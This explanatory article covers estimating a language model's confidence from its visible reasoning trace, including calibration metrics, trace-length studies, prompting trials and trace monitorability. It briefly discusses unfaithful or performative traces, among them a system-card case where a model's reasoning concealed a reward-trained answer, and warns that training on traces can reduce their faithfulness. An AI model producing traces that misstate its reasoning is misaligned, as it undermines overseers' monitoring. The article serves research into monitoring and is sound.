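# Reading a language model's confidence from its visible reasoning while leaving it free to reason as it chooses

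## What a reasoning trace is and how confidence is measured

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before it gives its answer. Researchers often call it a chain of thought, and some products label it "extended thinking". It may contain calculations, false starts, checks, and remarks such as "maybe" or "not sure". A reader deciding whether to rely on the answer might hope to use those remarks to judge how likely the answer is to be right. This is most interesting when nobody has told the model how to think, because the model then makes the remarks unprompted and collecting them takes no extra work.

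*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions that models should often decline to answer, includes a trace that shows the difficulty. A model called s1.1 32B was asked, in a multiple-choice problem, how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. The researchers had deleted the text before the question, including the facts needed to solve it. The model writes that the ladder's length is missing. It tries 5 metres, 6 metres and 3√2 metres, writes that "this is going in circles", then assumes that option B is correct and works backwards from there. Its final answer is "6*sqrt(2) B", with no caveat.

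A reader can safely conclude that the problem lacks a fact, which can be checked against the question, and that B is probably a guess. The reader shouldn't conclude from this trace that the model concealed its doubts, because the experimenters forced a final answer after about 4,000 tokens of reasoning and the trace breaks off in mid-thought. One transcript also can't show how often doubts like these go with wrong answers. A researcher would need many traces, a record of which answers were right, and a clear definition of "confidence" to measure that.

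### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the lengthened text becomes the input for the next step. The trace is therefore part of what the model works from when it reaches the answer. With Q for the question, T for a trace and A for an answer,

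$$P(A \mid Q) = \sum_T P(T \mid Q)\,P(A \mid Q, T).$$

A model can produce many different traces for the same question, leading to different answers, and the trace on the screen is one of those possible traces, sampled at random.

Older models wrote out their reasoning when prompted to. Developers train reasoning models to do it at length, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out that the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether the trace is valid. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace to the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, because training shapes both only through what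 they contribute to a rewarded answer. So this kind of training does not reward a model for writing "not sure" when it is likely to be wrong. If hedges do tend to accompany errors, the link is a by-product, and a different training run could weaken it.

Korbak and colleagues also explain that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, uses the written text as working memory, so any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through that text at some point. On hard problems, then, a model does some of its necessary reasoning in the text. On easier ones, it may write out reasoning that it does not need.

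Many users never see the raw reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the Claude API returns a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw trace. On newer models, the API omits even the summary unless the developer requests it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a similar policy for o3 and o4-mini, which show users only summaries of their reasoning. The raw text is available from models that people can run themselves, such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* contrasts on this point with the company's hosted models. Policies have also changed over time. According to *extended thinking*, an older Anthropic documentation page, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking output while the Claude 4 models returned summaries, so two studies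 of "Claude's reasoning" may be based on quite different kinds of text.

A summariser that keeps the key ideas may well drop a hedge such as "hmm, wait", so a reader who finds no hedges in a summary cannot tell whether the model wrote none or the summariser cut them. A developer can still estimate the length of the original trace without reading it, because Anthropic bills for the full number of thinking tokens.

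### Three meanings of confidence

The first possible meaning of "confidence" is the probability that the answer is right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so this probability has to be the fraction of right answers in a group that shares some feature, such as a trace without hedges. The fraction depends on which group is chosen. Answers whose traces have no hedges may almost always be right on school arithmetic but much less often on graduate physics.

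Measured confidence is an estimate of the model's certainty from something other than its own report. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, take it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$C = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \max_{a_t} P(a_t \mid H, I, a_{<t})\right)^{1/n}$$

Here H is the prompt plus the reasoning so far, I is the instruction asking for an answer, and n is the number of tokens in that answer. Confidence is the n-th root of the product of the most likely token's probability at each step of the answer. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a product of 0.684 and a confidence of about 0.88.

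That figure depends on the trace before it. Once a model has written "so x = 7", the token 7 will probably score high whether or not the algebra was sound. Repeated sampling avoids this by running the question several times from the start. If seven runs out of ten end in the same answer, the measured confidence is 0.7. In the notation above, this method estimates P(A | Q), whereas the token method estimates P(A | Q, T), but it takes ten runs instead of one. Semantic entropy refines it by grouping the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how widely they vary. A researcher with access to the activations can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as "this question is answerable" from the model's internal state. Users of commercial reasoning models have fewer options. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) notes that those services do not expose the probabilities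 of reasoning tokens.

Stated confidence is the model's answer when someone asks how sure it is. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a prompt that shows the model a question and its own answer, defines uncertainty as the probability that the answer is wrong, and tells the model to reflect briefly on both possibilities before giving a value. An uncertainty of 0.2 is therefore a confidence of 0.8. The model generates this number as it does any other text, and training may have pushed it towards sounding assured or modest.

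These quantities can differ sharply on the same question. Suppose a model has learned a wrong date for a battle from its training data. It may give that date in ten runs out of ten and report 95% confidence, yet be wrong every time. Hedges in a trace are evidence outside these three categories. A reader might use them to estimate the chance that the answer is right, but they could track the model's measured confidence closely and still predict correctness poorly.

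### Calibration, ranking and coverage

A set of confidence scores is calibrated when the scores match the results, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

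$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

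AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination and depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

An invented example shows how far ECE and AUROC can diverge. A model gives ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and three answers in each group are right. Accuracy is 0.30 below confidence in the 90% group and equal to it in the 60% group. Each group is half the total, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15, which may look tolerable. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 6 pairs, the lower score in 6, and the same score in 12. AUROC is therefore (6 + 12/2)/24 = 0.5, which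 means the scores carry no information about which answers are right.

The table sets this beside two other ways of scoring the same ten answers.

| Scores on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (three right), 60% on five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 30% on the six right answers, 20% on the four wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1 |

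Giving 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing between answers. The scores of 30% and 20% are absurdly low for the right answers, and they have the worst Brier score in the table, yet they separate right from wrong without a single mistake. Someone who knew the outcomes for enough past answers could relabel 30% as "almost certainly right" and repair the calibration. No relabelling of a flat 60% could produce a ranking. (Ten answers are of course far too few for a real test; with five in a bin, one lucky guess moves the accuracy by 20 points.)

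Most signals from a trace are uncalibrated in this sense at first. A researcher can compute AUROC directly from a count of hedges, but ECE and the Brier score require probabilities. Converting the count into a probability requires traces with known outcomes from the same model and similar questions.

When a system may decline to answer, coverage is the share of questions it answers itself instead of passing them to a person or another check. Coverage should be reported with the accuracy on that share. If the model in the example answers only at 90% confidence, coverage is 50% and accuracy is still 60%, so handing over the other half does not improve accuracy. Accepting only the answers scored 30% in the table's last row would give 60% coverage at 100% accuracy. AUROC alone does not determine these figures, because they also depend on how hard the questions are.

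### Degrees of interference with the reasoning

Passive reading takes the trace as the model wrote it, with no instruction about how to reason. Pandey and colleagues, for instance, divide the number of hedges in a trace by one plus the number of checking phrases. Their setup still interferes slightly, because the prompt asks for a percentage along with the answer and the model reasons with that request in its context. Product settings such as OpenAI's effort parameter also influence how much the model thinks, so trace lengths at low and high effort are not comparable.

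Asking a model about its confidence after it has finished reasoning cannot change the existing trace. The model's reply is new text, which may or may not agree with that trace. Researchers can also ask questions partway through. Liu and colleagues interrupt some traces at the word "wait" and prompt the model to answer at that point. Because a transcript can be copied, an experimenter can question the model on the copy and let the original run continue undisturbed.

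Asking the model to voice doubt while it reasons is a larger step, because it will then hedge partly because it was told to. A model told to flag every uncertainty may write "not sure" on questions it would get right anyway. Instructions about the final answer can also affect hedging in the reasoning that precedes it. Liu and colleagues tell their models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacks information, which encourages the models to look for missing information. An answering prompt in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* pushes in the opposite direction by asking for a best guess "without indicating uncertainty". Either instruction could change the number of hedges in the reasoning without changing how hard the question is.

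Users can prescribe the steps of a model's reasoning. A prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) lists five: clarify the question, form an answer, reflect on how certain it is, revise the wording to match, and avoid overstatement or understatement. If every response contains a reflection because the prompt required one, the presence of a reflection no longer distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. The steps may also change the answer, in which case they have altered both the confidence signal and what it should predict.

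Training has the deepest effect on traces because it changes the model, and so every trace it writes afterwards, with or without an instruction. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper about training models to reason about their uncertainty, uses a system prompt that requires an analysis of possible errors and a confidence between 0 and 1 after the answer. Other developers might reward the trace directly for being short, for valid steps or for a certain style. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could make traces less faithful to how models reach their decisions, though they say it could also lead models to reason more safely. A developer who penalised hesitant writing might get traces with less hesitation but just as many errors.

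Interfering with a model's reasoning may still be worthwhile. If a model gave better warnings when it followed a template, users would have good reason to want the template. But those warnings would be weak evidence about what we can learn from the same model's reasoning when it is left alone.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is narrower and more practical. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, where a monitor is a second model that reads the output. They focus mainly on harmful behaviour, which developers' evaluations test for, but the property can also be that the answer is wrong. Under their definition, a trace can be monitorable without being faithful. Monitorability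 also depends on the reader as much as on the text, so a faithful trace in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that does not know French.

A transcript that Anthropic printed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report on that model, shows how the two can separate. The model works out the area of a triangle and gets 24. It then keeps writing 48, calls this an accident, blames a demon, computes 24 again, and gives 48 as its final answer. Anthropic's explanation is that a faulty label had rewarded 48 during training, and its analysis of the model's internals found a feature that promotes "48" already active while the model was reading the problem. Nothing in the trace mentions this. As an account of why the model answered 48 it is wrong, or at best badly incomplete, and yet anyone who read it would distrust the answer. (The episode comes from training, and Anthropic did not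 see distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use.)

Less dramatic traces could predict errors for similar reasons, since a slip in the algebra or a string of abandoned attempts can appear in the text even when much of the computation does not. But a faithful trace may give no sign of an error to a reader who doesn't know the facts, as when a model reasons carefully from the wrong date for a battle. Expressions of doubt can also mislead when the reasoning is performative, meaning that the text reads as deliberation although the model's answer is already fixed.

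## Trials of telling models how to reason

If telling models how to reason made their answers much more accurate, developers would have to choose between accuracy and an undisturbed trace. For models trained to reason, such instructions seem to improve accuracy only slightly. However, the best-documented trial tested only the instruction "think step by step", which constrains a model far less than a list of steps to follow.

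### Step-by-step prompting in earlier models

With earlier models, users usually asked for written reasoning by adding an instruction such as "think step by step". For *To CoT or not to CoT?* (CoT stands for chain of thought), Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for comparisons of this kind of prompt with one that asks for the answer straight away. They found 1,218 results in 110 papers. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with the prompt and 56.1 without it.

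Sprague and colleagues' own tests, on 20 datasets and 14 models, gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. They found that the written steps mainly helped models carry out calculations, and that handing the model's plan to a separate solver program worked better still. Writing out steps did little for commonsense questions, such as where on a river an upright cup could catch water. One of the few exceptions outside mathematics and logic was a study that asked models to state their confidence, where step-by-step prompting also helped.

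On some tasks, the instruction made performance worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for such tasks among those where psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. One task uses an artificial grammar, a small set of rules about which letters may follow which. People who have seen enough strings from a grammar can often recognise new ones without being able to explain how. The researchers built 100 grammars, showed the model 15 valid strings from one of them, and asked whether another string fit the same grammar. Half of the 4,400 test strings were valid and half had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%.

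GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed. A plausible explanation is that the evidence consists of many small regularities spread over the examples, and a model that first writes out a rule tends to answer from that rule even if it is too simple.

This result doesn't favour free reasoning over prescribed reasoning. The researchers also ran o1-preview, an early reasoning model that chose its own approach, on 440 of the problems. It scored 57.7%, against 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. Because these are different models, the 36.3-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but o1-preview's freedom to choose a strategy clearly didn't prevent its low score. When the researchers steered models towards methods better suited to the grammar task, scores improved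 but stayed well below those for direct answers.

Reasoning in words also made all six vision models tested worse at recognising faces. With reasoning, models needed up to 331% more rounds of practice to learn labels that mostly followed a rule but had exceptions. On three other tasks where reasoning makes people do worse, it did not consistently harm the models. For instance, it generally helped them spot logical inconsistencies, probably because they know far more formal logic than the people in the original experiment. The human studies are therefore a good way to find tasks where reasoning might harm a model, but they don't establish whether it will.

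### The Wharton trial

By 2025 many models wrote out their reasoning without being asked. In a Wharton School report from June of that year, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested whether telling models to think step by step still helped. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They tested five ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three reasoning models (o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

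One prompt told the model to give only the answer, without explanation or thinking. Another told it to think step by step. A third condition dropped both instructions and the required answer format. The researchers ran every question 25 times under each condition. One score averaged all the runs, while others counted the questions a model got right in all 25 runs, in at least 90% of them, or in at least 51%.

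Among the ordinary models, step-by-step prompting raised the average most for Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 13.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 11.7%. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. On the strict score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three models got worse, including Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2%. In the report's abstract, Meincke and colleagues explain that the prompt can make answers more variable and occasionally cause errors on questions the model would otherwise get right.

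The reasoning models gained little on any score from step-by-step prompts. The average score rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash's all-correct score fell by 13.1%. The step-by-step requests took 20 to 80% longer, adding 10 to 20 seconds.

These gains are relative to a prompt that told the models not to think, and it's unclear how far a reasoning model obeys such a prompt. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites studies in which models kept reasoning after being told to answer directly. So the trial shows that asking a reasoning model to think step by step adds little to what it does anyway, but not how the model would respond to a detailed procedure. The trial also used only one set of science questions, although Meincke and colleagues found that other wordings of the step-by-step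 prompt made a negligible difference.

The variability matters to anyone estimating how reliable an answer is. An invented example has two questions, each run 25 times under two prompts.

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average accuracy | Questions right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 25 of 25 right | 0 of 25 right | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Think step by step | 15 of 25 right | 15 of 25 right | 60% | 0 of 2 |

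The second prompt has higher average accuracy. But under the first, a reader who has learned which kinds of question the model can handle could predict every outcome, giving an AUROC of 1. Under the second, both questions have the same 60% chance of a right answer, so a score based on the question alone has an AUROC of 0.5. To do better, the reader would need evidence from the individual run, such as its trace.

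Variable answers make some errors easier to detect. Repeated sampling can't expose an error that the model makes in every run, such as the wrong date for a battle. Under the second prompt, the runs disagree, which warns the user of a possible error, and a majority vote would get both questions right. The extra variability therefore does more harm to a user who sees only one run than to one who sees several. Because of this variability, a developer who changes the prompt has to measure reliability again, as accuracy figures from the old prompt may no longer hold for the same questions.

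### What developers advise

Developers' advice has largely moved in the same direction as the trials. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* is undated, but it covers o1, o3 and o4-mini, which places it around 2025. In it, OpenAI advises against prompts such as "think step by step" because these models already reason internally and such prompts can sometimes hinder them. OpenAI recommends stating constraints and a specific goal instead, but also suggests encouraging the model to keep going until it meets the success criteria.

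OpenAI went further for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Its *Model guidance* recommends describing the outcome and avoiding step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". According to OpenAI, older prompts often over-specified the process because older models needed the help, but with GPT-5.5 the same instructions can add noise, narrow the model's search or make answers mechanical. For example, a developer might tell a customer-service system which facts a decision must rest on and when to stop, but not the order in which to check the facts.

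In its tips for extended thinking, as of October 2025, Anthropic advised starting with a general request to think hard about a task and adding specific steps only if the results called for it. It said Claude's approach may be better than any a person could prescribe. One example replaces a numbered recipe for algebra (identify the variables, set up the equation, solve for x) with a request to consider several approaches and try another if the first fails. Anthropic also said Claude can follow complex structured steps well, and it recommended asking for checks, such as running test cases before finishing code. It suggested reading the thinking output to decide which instructions to add. This is harder with newer models that return only a summary of their thinking.

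Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* told users they could guide the model's thinking, for example by asking it to reflect on the quality of the results each time it used a tool. The company's current page, *Prompting best practices*, covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 and opens with guidance for individual models that behave differently from the rest. So a prompt that suits one model may need changing for the next.

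These recommendations are product guidance, not controlled findings. They are worth having because the companies see far more use of their models than any outside researcher does, but they come without the trial sizes or error rates a reader would need to check them. They also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as speed and cost. None of them concerns whether a freely written trace is a better guide to confidence.

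### Where structure raised accuracy

The best evidence for structured reasoning comes from training models to use it. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) took existing reasoning traces for a million mathematics problems. They cut each trace wherever a cue such as "Wait" or "Hmm" suggested a new step, and labelled each piece as an attempt. A larger model then wrote a short conclusion for every attempt. The researchers trained two small models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the restructured traces, and copies of the same models on the original traces for comparison.

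Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the structured version raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 71.0 to 73.6 and the other model's from 63.6 to 68.7. (The paper's headline gains of 3.66% and 8.08% are relative.) About nine-tenths of the other model's gain came from two small sets of competition problems. Its score rose from 33.3 to 53.3 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and from 75.0 to 87.5 on AMC 2023, but it fell on GSM8K.

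The researchers also tested whether the extra text alone might explain the improvement. They replaced every word of the conclusions with a blank symbol, keeping the length the same, and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. Its average still reached 72.2, so nearly half of the 2.6-point gain did not depend on the content of the conclusions. But the blanked version kept the divisions between attempts, so the test can't separate the benefit of extra length from that of splitting the work into pieces.

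This is a case for a trained format, which still lets a model try any method inside an attempt as long as it then writes down what it found. Sarwar and colleagues did not use prompting to get this structure, and they report that publicly available reasoning models were poor at following instructions to produce it. The attempts may still contain hesitation, but the summarising model was told to go straight to the result, so anyone who reads only the conclusions would probably miss remarks that might have signalled doubt.

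*StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested five prompted reasoning styles on five kinds of task, using 15 open models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. One style was ordinary step-by-step prose, two were terser and used short drafts or symbolic sketches, and two explored several branches or backtracked from dead ends. No style was best everywhere. Step-by-step prose did best on school arithmetic, symbolic sketches did best on logic questions, and branching and backtracking helped mainly with large models on hard, open-ended puzzles.

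On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the logic questions varied with the reasoning style, from 29.4% with backtracking to 51.8% with sketches. The best fixed style averaged 54.0% over the five tasks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to choose a style for each question, and the trained model averaged 58.8%. Picking the best fixed style for each task would have averaged about 55.2%, so matching styles to tasks doesn't explain all of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from new styles the model developed, since training gave it a bonus when a new style led to a right answer.

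*StyleBench* is weaker evidence for prescribing steps than it may appear. The Qwen experiment compares prescribed styles with one another and with the trained selectors, but it has no condition in which the model reasons as it likes. Some of the figures also conflict. Guo and colleagues write that medium-sized models scored little more than 6% at best on commonsense questions, yet they report at least 73% on the same dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model, which falls in their medium group. With that dataset excluded, the model trained to choose still leads the best fixed style by about five points. The results most naturally suggest that choosing a good strategy helps and that a model can learn to do it, which supports leaving the model free to choose more than it supports prescribing a fixed method.

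A prescribed procedure can also help when it removes a known source of error. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning models on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what the people in a story believe. It reports that the models searched for ways to justify the answers on offer, much as the model in the ladder problem assumed option B and worked backwards. On HiToM, a benchmark with beliefs nested up to four deep, removing the multiple-choice options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.691. The paper also tests a two-stage procedure, in which a model reasons without the options and then matches its conclusion to them. This helped on HiToM but not on two other benchmarks with more open-ended questions, where the model often reached a sensible conclusion that was not among the options.

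On this evidence, step-by-step prompts are most useful for older or smaller models that don't reason unprompted, and for work involving calculation or formal rules. Prescribing a procedure to a reasoning model makes sense when the procedure is itself required, as when an auditor has to see certain checks in a certain order, or when it corrects a fault found in testing. Otherwise, stating the goal and constraints and letting the model decide how to reason loses little accuracy.

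### Longer thinking is a separate choice

Advice against prescribing a model's reasoning steps doesn't imply that the model should think for as long as possible. A developer can set a high reasoning effort without dictating any steps, or cap the length of the trace without specifying its content. The evidence on length is mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that accuracy often rises as traces get longer, then falls.

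Gong and colleagues found some of the largest effects. On HiToM, o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. Qwen3-8B, an open model whose thinking mode can be turned on and off, scored 0.558 without thinking and 0.481 with it. When the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and forced an answer, the score rose to 0.706. In a related test, they cut a model off once it had written "wait" too many times, and one 32-billion-parameter model improved from 0.571 to 0.701.

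An output limit may account for part of this. Where the settings allowed, the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. A model that reached the limit before answering would be marked wrong, and forcing an earlier answer could correct that error without improving the model's reasoning. Long thinking also did not hurt performance everywhere. On the same benchmark, the larger Qwen3-32B scored 0.680 with thinking on and 0.586 with it off. On ToMBench, a broader set of social questions, the reasoning models outperformed their ordinary counterparts in every family.

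Extended thinking can help or hurt even within commonsense questions. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that it helped with questions about social intent, where a literal first reading is often wrong. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer as it reasoned.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, provides a cleaner comparison by changing only the thinking mode and keeping the model and prompt the same. The test, IFEval, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing a set number of words. Across five sizes of Qwen3, turning thinking on lowered the pass rate by 0.55 to 3.52 points. These average drops were small, but 10 to 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

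Turning thinking on raised scores by 5.3 points on requirements that needed counting or coordination across the whole response, but lowered them by 8.5 points on those that depended on exact local form, where a single stray character means failure. Longer final answers explain much of that loss, which shrank to around 2 points among pairs of answers with similar lengths. Senthil Kumar drew up these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the same split then appeared in all four models from a second family, Hunyuan. Overall, thinking improved three of those four models and left the other unchanged.

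A developer who increases a model's thinking may thus see almost no change in average accuracy while the model starts failing on different requests. These results fit OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5, which is to start with medium effort and raise it only when tests show a measurable gain, because more effort can lead to overthinking when instructions conflict or the model has no clear stopping point. Forcing a model to think for longer can also change how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A developer who plans to read confidence from traces should therefore first choose the effort setting by testing it on the tasks that matter, then keep it fixed while collecting the traces.

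## Correlations between a trace's length or structure and correctness

After choosing an effort setting, a developer can start with a trace's length, its simplest feature. In most studies, wrong answers have longer traces on average than correct ones, so ranking answers from shortest trace to longest roughly orders them from most to least reliable. Measuring length requires no special prompt or second run.

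### Length as a confidence score

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested trace length on six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six descend from Qwen2.5, so the researchers could compare them with ordinary Qwen2.5 models. They used ten datasets, including medical exams, science questions and trivia, and also asked the models to state their confidence.

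Averaged over datasets and prompts, the AUROC of trace length was within about 0.03 of that of stated confidence. For OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) to 0.810 on TriviaQA (factual knowledge). For an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average was only 0.558. Length worked about as well when the prompt asked only for an answer, so the request for a confidence figure doesn't explain the result. Length and stated confidence also carried partly different information. Putting them on the same scale and adding them gave the best AUROC in 110 of 120 combinations of 32-billion-parameter model, prompt and dataset.

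Devic and colleagues attribute the effect to "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" that tend to appear where the model assigned substantial probability to several continuations. Each fork can start another line of reasoning, so a model with more forks would write more. In the reasoning models they checked, longer traces contained more of these tokens, with a median rank correlation well above 0.8. Counting the 50 tokens with the highest uncertainty predicted correctness about as well as length did, averaging 0.738 for OpenThinker2-32B. But a longer text contains more of almost every word, so these correlations are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it.

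A further experiment tested whether the effect came from the way the training algorithm handles length. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, divides each response's training signal by its length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which could teach a model to write more when it is failing. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO raised the average AUROC of length from 0.558 to 0.585, and a variant without the division raised it to 0.591. Both increases are small, but the effect doesn't depend on the division.

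### Differences between tasks and models

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) disputes that reasoning training is what makes a trace's length predict correctness. The study's eight models include Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B twice each, once with thinking on and once with it off. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929. The four reasoning models averaged 0.872 and the other four 0.878. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest AUROC.

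Althoubi attributes the disagreement with Devic and colleagues to answer format. Length scored 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where lengths vary less. Format may be the reason, but the comparison can't separate format from subject, because all the open-ended problems are mathematical and neither multiple-choice set is mainly mathematics.

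Multiple choice also limits every confidence signal, because some right answers are lucky guesses and nothing in the model's output distinguishes them from unlucky ones. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, Althoubi's limit is

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

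The first term is the share of right answers that the model knew, which an ideal signal would rank above every wrong answer. The second is half the share that were lucky guesses, because a signal can rank those above wrong answers only by chance. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the four-option GPQA-Diamond questions right. By this formula, it knew 18.1% of the answers, more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses, and no signal could score above 0.735.

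In all eight models, the AUROC of length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. This drop was the largest of any signal in six models and almost tied for the largest in the other two. Raw length has no weights to fit, so a badly fitted formula can't be the cause. Lucky guesses on the two multiple-choice benchmarks probably explain part of the drop.

In *U-Space* (2026), Braun, Loose and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.686 for output length across three newer open models and four benchmarks. Wrong answers tend to have longer outputs, but at that AUROC the wrong answer still has the shorter output in nearly a third of right-wrong pairs. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, length's AUROC fell to 0.524, as expected when lengths are nearly equal. TokUR, which estimates uncertainty by slightly altering the model's weights and rerunning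 the text, also fell, by 0.094 from 0.696, so much of its apparent predictive power came from length. The researchers also padded the reasoning with irrelevant filler while keeping the question and answer fixed. Padding can't make an answer more or less correct, so a confidence score that changes with it is responding to length itself.

The relation between length and accuracy also differs between models on the same problems. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 150 MATH-500 problems three times on each of four models and sorted each model's 450 traces into tenths by length. The table gives the accuracy for four of those tenths.

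| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Second-longest tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% |

For DeepSeek-R1 and the small model distilled from it, an unusually long trace is a strong sign of a wrong answer. Accuracy also declines with length for QwQ and Qwen3, but it recovers in the longest tenth of traces. Zhai and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled model write more when they struggle, while QwQ and Qwen3 write long traces by habit. They call Qwen3's curve essentially flat, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 100% to 68.9%. Each tenth has only 45 traces, though, so a few problems can shift these figures. The differences between models support Pandey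 and colleagues' complaint that trace length is inconsistent across models.

The relationship may be reversed on some tasks. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports slightly better scores with longer traces for most models. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score, which balances finding real causal links against inventing false ones, rose from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 in the longest. The correlation was statistically significant for only two models and below 0.2 in both. Still, when a task requires finding everything in a text, a short trace may mean that the model missed something.

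### Why a fixed cut-off fails

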